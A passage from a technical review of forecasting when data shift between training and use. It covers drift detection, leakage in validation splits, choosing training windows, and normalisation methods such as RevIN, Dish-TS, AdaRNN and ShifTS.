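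Researchers compared three detectors on three series of about 800,000 measurements from telecommunications equipment. One detector ignored autocorrelation, one removed it first by prewhitening, and a new test corrected for it. Each had a threshold meant to give a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a million steps. On the first series, the uncorrected detector found 889 changes, prewhitening found 3,100 and the new test found 4,030. For changes that both detected, the uncorrected detector took 29 steps on average and the new test took 2. Nobody knows the true number of changes, so a higher count doesn't prove that a detector is better. The new test also needs enough data to estimate the autocorrelation. In simulations with strong autocorrelation and a short initial estimation period, it did worse than the uncorrected detector.

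Published comparisons of drift detectors may not reveal the problems that serial correlation causes. *CaDrift* (2026) tested three popular generators of artificial drifting data and found no serial correlation in any of them.

### Many variables and repeated tests

Testing many variables makes a false alarm likely, even with independent data. If nothing has changed, 50 independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 92 percent chance of giving at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 would need a p-value below 0.001. The correction is strict, but Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate corrected tests performed about as well as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

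A Bonferroni correction works only if the individual p-values are valid, so the correction for autocorrelation has to come first. With the autocorrelation of 0.9 used earlier, a test of means that ignores it still gives a false alarm for 45 percent of unchanged variables, even at the 0.1 percent level.

Repeating a test every day causes the same difficulty. Independent daily tests at the 5 percent level produce a false alarm every 20 days on average, so a forecaster who wants one every 1,000 days might set the level to 0.1 percent. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) warns that this calculation fails when successive tests use overlapping windows. Their results are correlated, so false alarms cluster and the average wait for the first one is longer than planned. The threshold is then higher than necessary, and the detector misses real changes without its users realising.

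### Whether larger shifts do more harm

A test can raise valid alarms without showing how much accuracy the model has lost. Many monitoring systems assume that a larger shift is more harmful. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this assumption on two frozen time-series foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, using three traffic datasets: METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, which record speeds at 207 and 325 sensors, and LargeST-SD, which records vehicle counts at 716.

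For each dataset, they constructed three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from most of the sensors to a held-out geographical cluster. They measured severity mainly by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average difference between the two sets of readings at the same percentile. Its units differ between datasets, so severities are comparable only within a dataset. The last two columns give the change in mean absolute error.

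| Dataset | Shift | Severity | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | weekend | 4.3 | −2% | −5% |
| METR-LA | off-peak | 6.8 | −28% | −36% |
| METR-LA | new sensors | 5.5 | +19% | +21% |
| PEMS-BAY | weekend | 4.2 | −51% | −48% |
| PEMS-BAY | off-peak | 7.4 | −53% | −55% |
| PEMS-BAY | new sensors | 3.5 | −20% | −20% |
| LargeST-SD | weekend | 55.1 | +29% | +8% |
| LargeST-SD | off-peak | 142.2 | −34% | −35% |
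| LargeST-SD | new sensors | 92.6 | −26% | −26% |

The shift to off-peak hours was the most severe in every dataset, yet both models' errors fell there. The largest increase in error came on LargeST-SD weekends, the least severe shift in that dataset. Across the nine settings, the rank correlation between severity and the change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). These results don't support a positive relationship, though nine settings are too few to establish a negative one.

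Part of the negative correlation arises because off-peak traffic is easier to predict. When Bishi and colleagues accounted for this by measuring accuracy relative to a simple historical average, the correlation was 0.02, so severity was uninformative. LargeST-SD weekends still had the largest loss.

The researchers explain the result by how the models treat their inputs. Both models subtract the mean of the lookback window, divide by its standard deviation, make a forecast and reverse the two steps. If every value rises by 100 vehicles, the forecast also rises by 100 and the error stays the same, but the Wasserstein distance is 100. This explanation is incomplete, because the correlation was still negative, at −0.56, when they measured severity on the normalised windows.

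The weekend failure suggests another reason. Chronos-2's error rose by 67 percent on Saturdays but by only 2 percent on Sundays. Its lookback window covered 128 hours, so on a Saturday it contained mostly weekdays and no earlier Saturday. The harm may therefore come from the difference between the window and the period being forecast, whereas the severity scores compare all weekdays with all weekends. Training on weekends clearly helped a traffic model, whose weekend error was 15.4 vehicles per 15 minutes when its training sample included them and 29.3 when the same design was trained on an equal number of weekday examples. Chronos-2's error was 26.1, worse than the historical average's 21.6.

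The evidence comes only from traffic data, and none of the three shifts is a gap in time, because the periods or sensors compared come from the same test period. Bishi and colleagues also cite other researchers who found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and foundation models' losses across separate datasets. A distance measure may therefore help rank very different datasets but still fail to rank the conditions within one dataset.

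### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods skip the distance and estimate the new error directly. Each relies on something staying the same during the gap.

If the rule from input to label is unchanged, the forecaster can estimate a model's error on the new data by reweighting its old errors to match the new inputs. Suppose a demand model's squared error is 9 on hot days and 1 on other days. If hot days go from 10 to 30 percent of the total, the expected error rises from 1.8 to 3.4. With many variables, the old-or-new classifier can supply the weights. If the old and new samples are the same size, an old example that the classifier gives probability p of being new gets the weight p/(1 − p). The method fails if the new inputs include conditions that never occurred before, or if the rule has changed, for example because people have bought air conditioners and demand on hot days is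 now higher.

Under label shift, the proportion of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of faulty machines and 10 percent of healthy ones. If it now flags 24 percent of all machines, 20 percent must be faulty, because 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 88 percent. Both estimates are wrong if the faults have started to look different.

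Other methods use the model's confidence. If a model predicts a variance with each forecast, and those variances have matched the actual squared errors in the past, their average over new forecasts estimates the mean squared error on the new data. This assumes that the variances still match the errors after the shift. Bishi and colleagues note that confidence-based estimates have sometimes outperformed distances on other kinds of data, but that uncertainty estimates can also become unreliable under shift. They suggest that the width of a forecaster's predicted range could be monitored for time series, but they have not tested this.

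Every method needs such an assumption. In the example with x and y, the unlabelled data are the same whether or not the rule has reversed, so any estimator gives the same estimate in both cases. The true error is 10 percent in one case and 90 percent in the other, so the estimate is off by at least 40 percentage points in one of them.

A few labels remove most of this uncertainty. If the true error rate is 10 percent, labelling 100 randomly chosen examples gives an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest labelling the examples that the old-or-new classifier most confidently identifies as new. This can quickly reveal whether a shift is harmful, but these unusual examples may be harder than the rest, so the model's error on them may overstate its overall error.

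## Choosing training and validation data when a gap lies ahead

A forecaster can train on newly labelled examples or hold them back as validation data for choosing between models and settings. The newest examples are usually the best for both purposes because they resemble the coming period more than older ones do. But holding back the latest six months leaves the training data at least six months out of date when the model is first used, and training on everything leaves no recent data for checking which settings work.

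### Training on the newest data

Cai and Ye measured both sides of this conflict on TabReD, a benchmark of eight industrial datasets with tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times. Few older datasets allow such a test. *TabReD* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that 53 existing datasets may drift over time, but only 15 have the timestamps needed to split them by date.

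TabReD's standard split trains on earlier data and validates on the data just before the test period. Cai and Ye moved these periods for three types of neural network, keeping the number of examples in each set constant. Moving the training period closer to the test, with the validation and test sets fixed, improved results by 1.62 percent on average. Moving the validation period further from the training data, with the training and test sets fixed, improved results by 0.59 percent. This second change made the gap before validation more like the gap before the test. A validation set right next to the training data favours settings that work well over a short gap.

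The larger average comes almost entirely from two datasets. When the training data were moved closer in time to the test data, the error on house prices fell by about 10 percent, and predictions of which customers would redeem an offer improved by about 3 percent. The other six datasets improved by less than 0.1 percent on average, and temperature forecasts became slightly worse with all three networks. Forecasters should therefore check how much the newest data matter in their own series.

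Cai and Ye train on the newest data and validate on data from before the training period. This assumes that the data drift at a similar rate throughout, so that predicting some months back is about as hard as predicting the same number of months ahead. A recent break in the data violates this assumption. In a separate comparison, moving the validation set from after the training data to before it made results 0.91 percent worse, which is less than the 1.62 percent gained from using newer training data.

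Across 11 methods, Cai and Ye's split improved on TabReD's by 2.18 percent. A random split into training and validation data improved on it by 2.17 percent, but its results were much less stable. The standard deviation of the scores rose by 154 percent on average with the random split and by 17 percent with Cai and Ye's. Two tree-based methods, with increases of 456 and 616 percent, account for much of the 154 percent average, and the median increase was 75 percent. Cai and Ye drew three random splits and counted the differences between them as part of the instability. That seems fair, since someone who draws only one split can't know whether it is a lucky one.

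They also tested whether models benefit from knowing the date. Giving three networks the year, month, day, hour, minute and second as separate numbers made results 0.39 percent worse on average. One likely reason is that the test period can contain a year that the model has never seen. Another is that December and January are neighbours, but their numbers, 12 and 1, are far apart. Cai and Ye's alternative represents time t by pairs of waves,

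sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where T is the length of a year, month, week or day, and larger values of k let the model fit more detailed patterns within each cycle. Together with an optional linear trend, these features improved results by 0.54 percent. Most of that came from the simplest network, which gained 1.31 percent, while one of the others gained only 0.01 percent.

Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) also found in *RainCheck* that using the raw year as an input can make predictions worse. They predicted whether it would rain the next day at 35 weather stations in Bangladesh. The squared error of their predicted probabilities was 7.4 percent lower than that of a seasonal average when the inputs included the year and the station, and 9.1 percent lower when both were left out.

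### Why random splits leak answers

The success of the random split on TabReD doesn't carry over to ordinary forecasting. In TabReD's tabular tasks, each row describes a separate case, such as an insurance quote or a delivery, rather than a window from a continuous series. Cai and Ye also used the random split only to separate training from validation data. Their test data always came later, so a leak between the two could have led them to choose a worse model but could not have inflated the final scores.

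In an autocorrelated series, a random split places most validation examples right beside training examples with nearly the same inputs and labels. A model can then do well by memorising the neighbours' labels, which won't help it predict the future. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, showed this with 3,000 steps of pure noise. Each label was the sum of the next 20 values, so neighbouring labels shared 19 of them. The inputs were moving averages of past values, and the model copied the label of the training example with the most similar inputs. Although nothing in the data was predictable, the predictions had a correlation of 0.318 with the labels when Li shuffled the examples and tested on each fifth in turn.

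Li then excluded all training examples within a certain distance of each test example. The false correlation fell from 0.340 with no exclusion to 0.134 with the nearest two steps excluded on each side, 0.040 with six and zero with 14.

The same leak affects neural networks on real tasks. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared cutting a series into windows before and after splitting it. In the worst case, with ten-fold cross-validation, cutting the windows first lowered the measured error by 19 percent, from 2.09 to 1.68, without making the model any better. Simple splits into two or three periods were less sensitive to the mistake.

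Answers can also leak between series. Alve and colleagues trained a random forest that received only the station and the date. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a rainy day above a dry one, was 0.889 under a random split. When they trained on data up to 1999 and tested from 2005, the AUC fell to 0.835, below the 0.859 of a seasonal average. Rain usually falls at many stations on the same day, and the random split put about 80 percent of the other stations' records from the day of each test record into the training data. The inflated score was higher than 0.879, the best result under the split by date for any model given the past week's rainfall. A researcher who relied on the random split would have preferred the model given no recent weather data.

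Splits by date often leave less data for training, so a lower score under one doesn't always indicate a leak. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) controls for this by using training sets of the same size for the random split. In that study, random and time-ordered tests gave similar results on currency data, where past prices contain little information that a model could use.

### Blocks, purging and embargoes

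Blocked cross-validation reduces the leak by cutting the series into consecutive blocks. With five blocks, each serves once as the test set while the model trains on the other four. Only examples near the edge of a block have close neighbours in the training data. In Li's noise experiment, using blocks reduced the false correlation from 0.318 to 0.004.

The examples at the edges can still leak, so researchers often leave out some training data on both sides of the test block. In finance, "purging" means deleting training examples whose labels cover some of the same dates as the test labels. An "embargo" deletes further examples after the test block, because events in the test period may still influence them. Li recommends a margin of

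H + cτ, with c between 2 and 3,

where H is the horizon and τ is the time over which the correlation between observations falls by half. If the correlation fades exponentially, a quarter of it remains after 2τ and an eighth after 3τ. For a horizon of 20 days and a τ of 10 days, the margin is 40 to 50 days.

No margin can correct for drift, because the model still trains on data from after the test period. Suppose a series rises by 10 units a year and a simple model predicts the average of its training data. With five years of data split into one-year blocks, the model tested on year 3 trains on years 1, 2, 4 and 5. Their average equals the level in year 3, so the drift causes no error. Over all five blocks, the average error is 15 units. In real use, the model would train on years 1 to 5 and predict year 6, with an error of 30 units.

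Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (*Evaluating time series forecasting models*, 2019) found a similar pattern in real data. They compared 11 ways of estimating a model's future error on 62 series. Each method produced its estimate from the first 70 percent of a series. The researchers then refitted the model on all of that data and measured its actual error on the remaining 30 percent. Ordinary shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series but was among the worst methods on the 31 non-stationary ones. There, the best methods always trained on earlier data and tested on later data, and one of them repeated this split at several randomly chosen dates. The models in the study predicted only the next value and received every label immediately, so the study didn't test how well the methods work when a long gap lies ahead.

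Li proves that if training data always come before test data, the share of the series in the smallest training set and the share used for testing can't add up to more than 1. Testing on the last 40 percent of a series therefore leaves at least one model with 60 percent or less to train on. Such a test tends to overestimate the error of the final model, which will have more training data.

### A dated example

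When training data come first, the most useful buffer reproduces the gap in real use. Suppose that at the end of each day, a utility forecasts electricity demand for the next seven days. Provisional meter readings arrive immediately and serve as inputs, but the verified readings used as labels take another 21 days. With no forecast lead, the 7-day horizon and the 21-day lag add up to a label delay of 28 days. Training and approving a new model takes two weeks, and the model then stays in use for 30 days.

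On 1 September 2026, the newest example with a complete label is the forecast of 4 August. A model trained on 1 September enters use on 15 September, when its newest training example is 42 days old. Validation should leave the same 42-day gap between the last training example and the first validation forecast.

The last 30 days of labelled examples run from 6 July to 4 August. Training data for the trial run ends on 25 May, 42 days before 6 July, which leaves out the examples from 26 May to 5 July. With one example per day, the `gap` parameter in scikit-learn's `TimeSeriesSplit` is therefore 41 (the default is 0).

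| | Trial run | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Newest training example | 25 May | 4 August |
| Training day, when that example's label is complete | 22 June | 1 September |
| First forecast | 6 July | 15 September |
| Last forecast | 4 August | 14 October |

A seven-day buffer, based only on the horizon, would prevent the training labels from overlapping the validation labels, but it would test a much younger model than the one the utility will use. A buffer much longer than 42 days would make the test harder than the real task. Alve and colleagues left five years between training and test data to limit the dependence between them. Their rainfall models had no skill beyond two days ahead, so day-to-day dependence alone would have justified a much shorter buffer. With the five-year buffer, their test measures how models perform when they are at least five years old.

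The trial run forecasts summer, but the final model will forecast autumn. The utility can run a second test by shifting the final model's dates back a year, training on data up to 4 August 2025 and forecasting 15 September to 14 October 2025. This test matches both the gap and the season, but it misses any change since then. Settings that do well in both tests are a safer choice than those that do best in only one.

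Once the utility has chosen its settings, it should refit the model on all examples up to 4 August. If it used the model from the trial run instead, the newest training example would be 113 days old on 15 September. Refitting largely resolves the conflict between training and validation, because the utility uses the newest data first to choose the settings and then to fit the model. Cai and Ye's comparison did not include refitting. Models trained on TabReD's standard split never learned from the newest data, so refitting them might also produce some of the reported gain.

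Forecasters can't validate a refitted model before using it, because no later labels exist. They often use validation data to decide when to stop training a neural network, so when refitting they have to reuse the number of training steps from the trial run. The training window should keep the same length, such as the latest 400 days, because keeping the same start date would make it longer. Li also points out that tests on shorter histories favour simpler models, since complex ones usually gain more from additional data.

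Picking the best of many settings makes its score look too good. If each score has a standard error of s, the best of N equally good settings can look better than it is by up to about s√(2 ln N), or about three standard errors for 100 settings. The utility could therefore choose its settings on the summer run and keep the previous autumn's run to measure the error of only the chosen setting.

### Reading a table of training cutoffs and test periods

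*Drift Happens* repeats the test at many dates and puts the scores in a table. It divides the data into periods, trains one model on everything up to the end of each period, and tests every model on every period. Each row is a training cutoff and each column is a test period. The diagonal shows each model's score on the last period it trained on, and the cells for later periods show its scores on data from after the cutoff.

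The errors in the following table are invented. Some years are harder to predict than others, and each year of model age adds 1 to the error.

| Trained through | Tested on 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| 2022 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| 2023 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 2024 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 11 |

The 2024 column shows the effect of a newer cutoff, because all four models are tested on the same data. The error falls by 1 with each newer cutoff. The first row can mislead, because the oldest model's error rises sharply in 2023 and then falls, but 2023 was a hard year for every model.

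*Drift Happens* summarises each table by its "decay", the difference between the average score on future periods and the average on the diagonal. In this example, the future cells average 13.5 and the diagonal 11.25, so the decay is 2.25, but the average effect of age in the future cells is only 1.67. The decay is larger because the future cells contain a harder mix of years, with three of the six in 2024 and none in 2021. The paper also plots "forgetting curves", which average all cells with the same gap. In this example, the curve is 11.25, 12.67, 14.5 and 14 for gaps of zero to three years, so error appears to fall at the end even though every model gets steadily worse with age. Subtracting the newest model's error within each column before averaging removes this distortion.

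Even a comparison within a column doesn't fully isolate the effect of age unless all the models train on windows of equal length. Otherwise the newer models, like the newer versions of GraphCast, have also trained on more data.

*Drift Happens* uses portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts, and it measures same-period performance on a random 30 percent of each period's data. In a time series, a random split would leak information about the test data into training and inflate the same-period scores, which would exaggerate the decay. A forecaster should instead hold out a whole block at the end of each period, with a buffer between it and the training data.

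The model that decays least isn't necessarily the best choice. On a century of school portraits, a large convolutional network's accuracy fell from about 93 percent on the diagonal to 79 percent on future years. A small, simple network lost only about half as much, but its accuracy on future years was 62 percent. The forecaster should compare models in the cells whose gap matches the planned use, which for the utility is about six to ten weeks after the cutoff.

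### Which history to train on

Forecasters can keep the whole history and give older examples less weight, instead of choosing a window length by trial and error. A common scheme multiplies the weight by a constant λ for each step back in time. With daily data and λ = 0.99, the weight halves about every 69 days. The weighted data have an effective sample size of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), or 199, and an average age of λ/(1 − λ), or 99 days.

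An equally weighted window of 199 days has the same effective size and average age as the weighted history, but it contains nothing from more than 199 days ago. A model trained on it in August would have no data from the previous autumn. The weighted history still puts about 14 percent of its total weight on days outside that window, including a little on every season.

An old period may resemble the coming one more than last month does. Masserano, Rangapuram and colleagues developed a method that searches for such periods (*Adaptive Sampling for Probabilistic Forecasting under Distribution Shift*, 2022). They first trained DeepAR, a neural network, on windows drawn evenly from the whole history. They then froze most of the network and retrained one layer on windows drawn more often from some periods than others. An automatic search chose the sampling pattern that gave the lowest error on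 the latest stretch of data. One pattern favoured recent windows, with probabilities that declined by a constant factor with each step back in time, and another could concentrate on two separate periods in the past.

The method improved on the original network by 8.4 percent on average across five datasets. Retraining the same layer with even sampling gave 6.7 percent, so most of the benefit came from the additional training. The published errors for each dataset reproduce the 6.7 percent but imply about 11 percent for the full method, so it is uncertain how much the sampling contributed. The sampling helped on Covid deaths, electricity and solar power, made no significant difference on road traffic, and worsened results on taxi demand. Covid deaths was the only dataset for which the search chose the pattern that favours recent data.

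Masserano and colleagues assume that the data don't shift between the most recent period and the forecast period. A long gap makes this doubtful. In the utility's case, the search would select periods that resemble July, while the model has to forecast late September. Validating on late September of the previous year would direct the search towards autumn, but it would mean relying on older evidence.

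The best length of training history can also depend on how long the model will stay in use. In *Hybrid Edge-HPC Systems for Low-Latency Data-Driven Inference*, Kurafeeva, Hartung and colleagues (2026) predicted airflow inside a large screened enclosure for citrus trees. Small computers on the farm ran the models, while a remote cluster needed about 135 minutes to simulate the airflow and train each replacement. For one type of neural network, training on 6 or 24 hours of past measurements gave the lowest error during the first six hours of use, and training on 48 hours gave the lowest error after that. Kurafeeva and colleagues therefore recommend a 6-hour history if the next model will arrive within six hours, and a 48-hour history otherwise.

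This is the reverse of the result for a steadily moving level, where a shorter window works better as the gap grows. The pattern here fits a process that returns to a mean. Wind conditions may persist for a few hours, so recent measurements are the best guide at first. Later, the usual daily pattern is a better guide, and 48 hours of data include two full daily cycles. The exact crossing point is doubtful because the caption of the figure meant to show it gives a range of only 30 minutes to 4 hours after the model's creation.

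A longer history also takes longer to train on, so the next model is deployed later and its newest training data is older by then. A fair comparison of history lengths should therefore give each one the buffer that its training time requires.

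## Making models less sensitive to shift

The process being forecast can change after the training data end, no matter how carefully the forecaster chose the data. Some models lose less accuracy than others after such a change, even without training on data from the gap. Most of these models rely on the lookback window, because its recent values already reflect the new conditions.

### Differencing

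The oldest approach is to predict changes instead of levels. If a series is a fixed level plus independent noise with variance σ², a frozen model that predicts that level has an expected squared error of σ². If the level then jumps by D, the model's expected squared error is σ² + D² from then on.

A model of the differences between neighbouring values, which average zero, predicts that the next value will equal the last. Its expected squared error is 2σ², because both values contain noise with variance σ². A jump of size D in the mean raises this error to 2σ² + D² for one step, after which it returns to 2σ². From the second step onwards, differencing gives a lower error than predicting the old mean when D² exceeds σ².

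Before the jump, however, differencing doubles the expected squared error. Over a gap of 100 steps with a jump of size D halfway through, the expected squared errors total 100σ² + 50D² for the frozen mean and 200σ² + D² for the last value. Differencing therefore has the lower total only if D² is more than about 2σ².

When predicting with the mean of the last n values, a larger n reduces error in calm periods but slows adaptation to jumps. The calm-period error is (1 + 1/n)σ². After a jump of size D, old values stay in the average for n steps and add a total squared error of D²(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n). With n = 10, the calm-period error is 1.1σ² and a jump adds 3.85D² in total, compared with 2σ² and D² for the last value alone.

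In work that began in the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argued that economic forecasts go badly wrong mainly because long-run averages and trends jump in this way, and much less because other coefficients change. Many economic models pull their forecasts back towards an estimated equilibrium, so when the equilibrium moves, they keep predicting a return to the old one.

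In the earlier series, where each value equals 10 plus half of the previous one, raising the constant to 20 raises the average from 20 to 40. When the series is at 40, the frozen model predicts 30, and it keeps predicting a fall that doesn't come. Its expected squared error is σ² + 100, compared with 4σ²/3 for a forecast that repeats the last value, as differencing does here. For any first-order autoregression, differencing lowers the expected squared error after the jump if D², the square of the change in the average, exceeds the variance of the series itself. Clements and Hendry also studied intercept corrections, which add the model's latest error to its next forecast and so have a similar effect.

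Differencing can also reduce the harm from a change in how the target responds to an input. Suppose that y = b·x + noise, where the noise is independent over time with variance σ², and that b has changed by δ since training. A frozen model of levels has a mean squared error of δ²E[x²] + σ². A model of changes predicts the last y plus the old b times the change in x, so its error is δ²E[(x_t − x_(t−1))²] + 2σ². If x has mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring values, these errors are δ² + σ² and 0.2δ² + 2σ², so differencing gives the lower error when 0.8δ² exceeds σ².

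All of this requires a recent value of the series. If a forecast skips k steps after the last observed value, the model has to predict the first k + 1 values at the new level using only values from before the shift. When k is zero, this is the single bad step counted above. A factory that waits weeks for a laboratory assay has no recent purity measurement to start from.

### Normalising each window

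Neural networks usually handle changes of level through normalisation. The standard method subtracts the mean of all the training data from each value and divides by their standard deviation. After a level shift, those statistics are out of date. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the statistics of each lookback window instead. For a window of 98, 100 and 102, it works as follows:

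1. Calculate the window's mean and standard deviation, which are 100 and 2.
2. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The window becomes −1, 0, 1.
3. Multiply by a learned number α and add another, β, both the same for every window. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, the window becomes −1.5, 0.5, 2.5.
4. Run the forecasting model on these values. Suppose it predicts 4.5.
5. Reverse step 3, which gives (4.5 − 0.5)/2 = 2.
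6. Reverse step 2, which gives 2 × 2 + 100 = 104.

If the whole series rises by 100, the window becomes 198, 200 and 202. Step 2 again gives −1, 0 and 1, so the network makes the same prediction and the final forecast is 204. If the fluctuations then double in size, the window becomes 196, 200 and 204, and the forecast is 208. The network's input is the same in both cases because step 2 removes the changes in level and scale.

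A window that straddles the jump is harder to handle. If it contains 100, 100 and 200, the mean is 133 and the standard deviation is 58, and neither describes the series before or after the jump. The network receives −0.58, −0.58, 1.15, a shape that may never have occurred in training. With a lookback window of 96 steps, the window straddles the jump for 95 steps.

Berthelier and colleagues tested which steps of the method matter by training the same transformer, PatchTST, with different versions of the method on electricity, solar and traffic data. The table gives squared errors for forecasts of 24 time steps from windows of 168.

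| Dataset | Standard normalisation | RevIN, loss in original units | RevIN, loss in normalised units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

Removing α and β left every number in the table unchanged. This makes sense because a flexible network can absorb a fixed rescaling of its inputs and outputs into its own parameters. Kim and colleagues had expected the difference between a lookback window and its horizon to stay roughly constant, so that a suitable extra layer could learn it. Berthelier and colleagues found that this difference is rarely constant in real datasets.

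The choice of units for the training loss mattered more, at least for electricity. In original units, a customer who uses 100 times as much power as another can produce squared errors 10,000 times as large, so training concentrates on the largest customers. Normalised units give all windows a similar weight. Training with them lowered even the error measured in original units.

The electricity test data contain new customers as well as new dates, so the very large gain there doesn't measure protection against a gap. A model that forecasts for customers of very different sizes needs some kind of rescaling even if nothing changes over time. The paper's averages also exaggerate RevIN's advantage over standard normalisation. The paper reports average improvements over no normalisation of 71 percent for RevIN and 7 percent for standard normalisation, but its published errors imply about 51 percent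 for standard normalisation.

On traffic, RevIN was worse than standard normalisation at every combination of window and horizon. The sensors' readings had similar levels and scales in the training and test periods, so there was little shift to remove, and RevIN discarded information about how busy a road was. Berthelier and colleagues found that it even increased the distance between the training and test distributions. A window's level can help to predict what comes next, as in their earlier example of a signal with a ceiling. A model could keep the original mean and standard deviation as extra inputs, but this would again expose it to levels absent from its training data.

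### Predicting the next level

RevIN gives a forecast the level and scale of the lookback window unless the network predicts a departure from them. The Dish-TS method of Fan and colleagues estimates separate values for the horizon. One small network calculates a level φ_b and a scale ξ_b for the lookback window. A second network receives the same window but predicts a level φ_h and a scale ξ_h for the horizon. If F is the forecasting model and x the window, the forecast is

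ŷ = ξ_h · F((x − φ_b)/ξ_b) + φ_h.

For the window 98, 100, 102, the second network might predict a level of 104, so F no longer has to predict the rise. To help the second network learn, Fan and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared difference between φ_h and the actual mean of the horizon.

In the simplest version of Dish-TS, each level is a learned weighted sum of the values in the window, passed through a function that shrinks negative results. The weights in an ordinary mean add up to 1, so when every value rises by 100, the mean does too. Learned weights might add up to 0.95, in which case φ_b rises by only 95 and the network's input still contains part of the shift. A jump larger than any in the training data therefore may not cancel out.

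The scales have a similar weakness. Each is the root-mean-square distance between the values in the lookback window and the corresponding level. In the example, this distance is 1.6 from a level of 100 but 4.3 from a level of 104. The predicted scale more than doubles because the predicted level is higher, even if the fluctuations stay the same size, and F has to compensate.

Fan and colleagues report that Dish-TS improved forecasts by an average of 28.6 percent for single series and 21.9 percent for several series forecast together. However, Zhao and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because they found it unstable when the target was a single series. Its benefit may depend on careful tuning.

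### Looking for a relation that stays the same

Normalisation adjusts the level and scale of the inputs. Other methods try to learn a relation between inputs and labels that held throughout the training data, in the hope that it will continue to hold. AdaRNN, by Du and colleagues, does this for recurrent neural networks, which process a window one step at a time and store information about earlier steps in a list of numbers called the hidden state.

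The method first cuts the training data into periods that are as different from one another as possible. To do this, it divides the history into ten equal parts and chooses boundaries between them, one at a time, that maximise the distance between the resulting periods. It then trains the network to predict accurately while keeping its hidden states similar across periods. The loss is

prediction loss + λ × average distance between the hidden states of each pair of periods,

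where λ sets the importance of the second term. The main experiments measure distance with maximum mean discrepancy, and the method learns which steps of the window should count most. Using the most dissimilar periods makes training a rehearsal for a difficult future, and in the paper's tests it gave better results than random boundaries.

AdaRNN's root-mean-square error in predicting air quality at four Beijing stations was 33 to 65 percent lower than that of an ordinary recurrent network, and 19 to 23 percent lower than that of STRIPE, the next-best method. The gains were smaller on other data. For a household's electricity use ten months or more after the training data ended, the error fell from 0.093 to 0.077, but a transformer without any matching reached 0.079. For stock prices two to five years after training, the correlation between predictions and outcomes rose from 0.106 to 0.115.

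Matching can increase error even if its main assumption, a fixed rule from input to label, is correct. Under the same rule, a cold winter brings higher electricity demand than a mild one. If the hidden states had exactly the same distribution in both winters, so would the predictions, and the model would underestimate demand in the cold winter and overestimate it in the mild one. When the average labels of two equally long periods differ by D, such exact matching adds at least D²/4 to the squared error. The weight λ must therefore be small enough to preserve real differences. Du and colleagues used 0.5 for air quality but only 0.001 for household electricity.

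ShifTS, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses other series that may help predict the target. Their example is influenza, which can follow extreme cold. The weather during the forecast period may matter more than the weather before it, but it is unknown when the forecast is made. The training data include both. The method takes the L values of these other series before the forecast starts and the H values after, cuts them into overlapping slices of length H, and learns a weight for each slice. It removes slices with below-average weights and adds up the rest to form a new series. Slices with high weights are supposed to have a stable relation to the target. When forecasting, the model predicts this new series from the lookback window and uses the result to improve its forecast. RevIN normalises the data at the start and reverses the normalisation at the end.

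The table shows mean squared errors for Crossformer, a transformer model, averaged over four horizons. IRM is a general method that searches for features whose best prediction rule is the same in every part of the training data. SAN normalises short slices of the window and predicts the statistics of future slices. The last two columns show errors on series from electricity transformers.

| Method | Influenza | Exchange rates | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
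|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| IRM | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| IRM and RevIN | 0.809 | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.202 |
| SAN | 0.757 | 0.415 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

On each dataset, RevIN alone achieved 95 to 99 percent of the improvement that ShifTS made over ordinary training. Most of the apparent gain against concept drift therefore came from handling changes in level and scale. With two networks that already normalise their windows, ShifTS still reduced the average error by 5 to 21 percent, depending on the dataset. Zhao and colleagues left out traffic and weather data because these were close to stationary, so the results come from series where such methods can help most.

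It's also unclear whether these remaining gains come from handling concept drift. When forecasting, ShifTS calculates everything from the lookback window, like any other forecaster. If the relation between that window and the future changes during the gap, the predicted extra series will be wrong too. Predicting the extra series may instead help the network learn more from the same training data. The gains were larger where the other series contained more information about the target during the forecast period, which fits this explanation and the paper's equally well.

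### Extrapolating the drift

If the rule has been moving in one direction, a forecaster might extrapolate it to the time of use. Suppose the forecaster knows the response b ten steps before the end of training and at the end, and extends the line through those two values for another ten steps. If b drifts steadily by d per step, this removes the frozen model's excess error of (10d)². But if b follows a random walk with step variance q, extrapolation doubles the expected excess error from 10q to 20q. If the forecaster extends the same line for 100 steps, the expected excess error is eleven times the frozen model's.

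Extrapolation amplifies estimation noise. If each estimate of b has an error variance of v, this noise adds v to the frozen model's excess error. With extrapolation, it adds 5v after ten steps and 221v after 100. Fitting a line through many past estimates reduces the effect of noise but relies more on old data.

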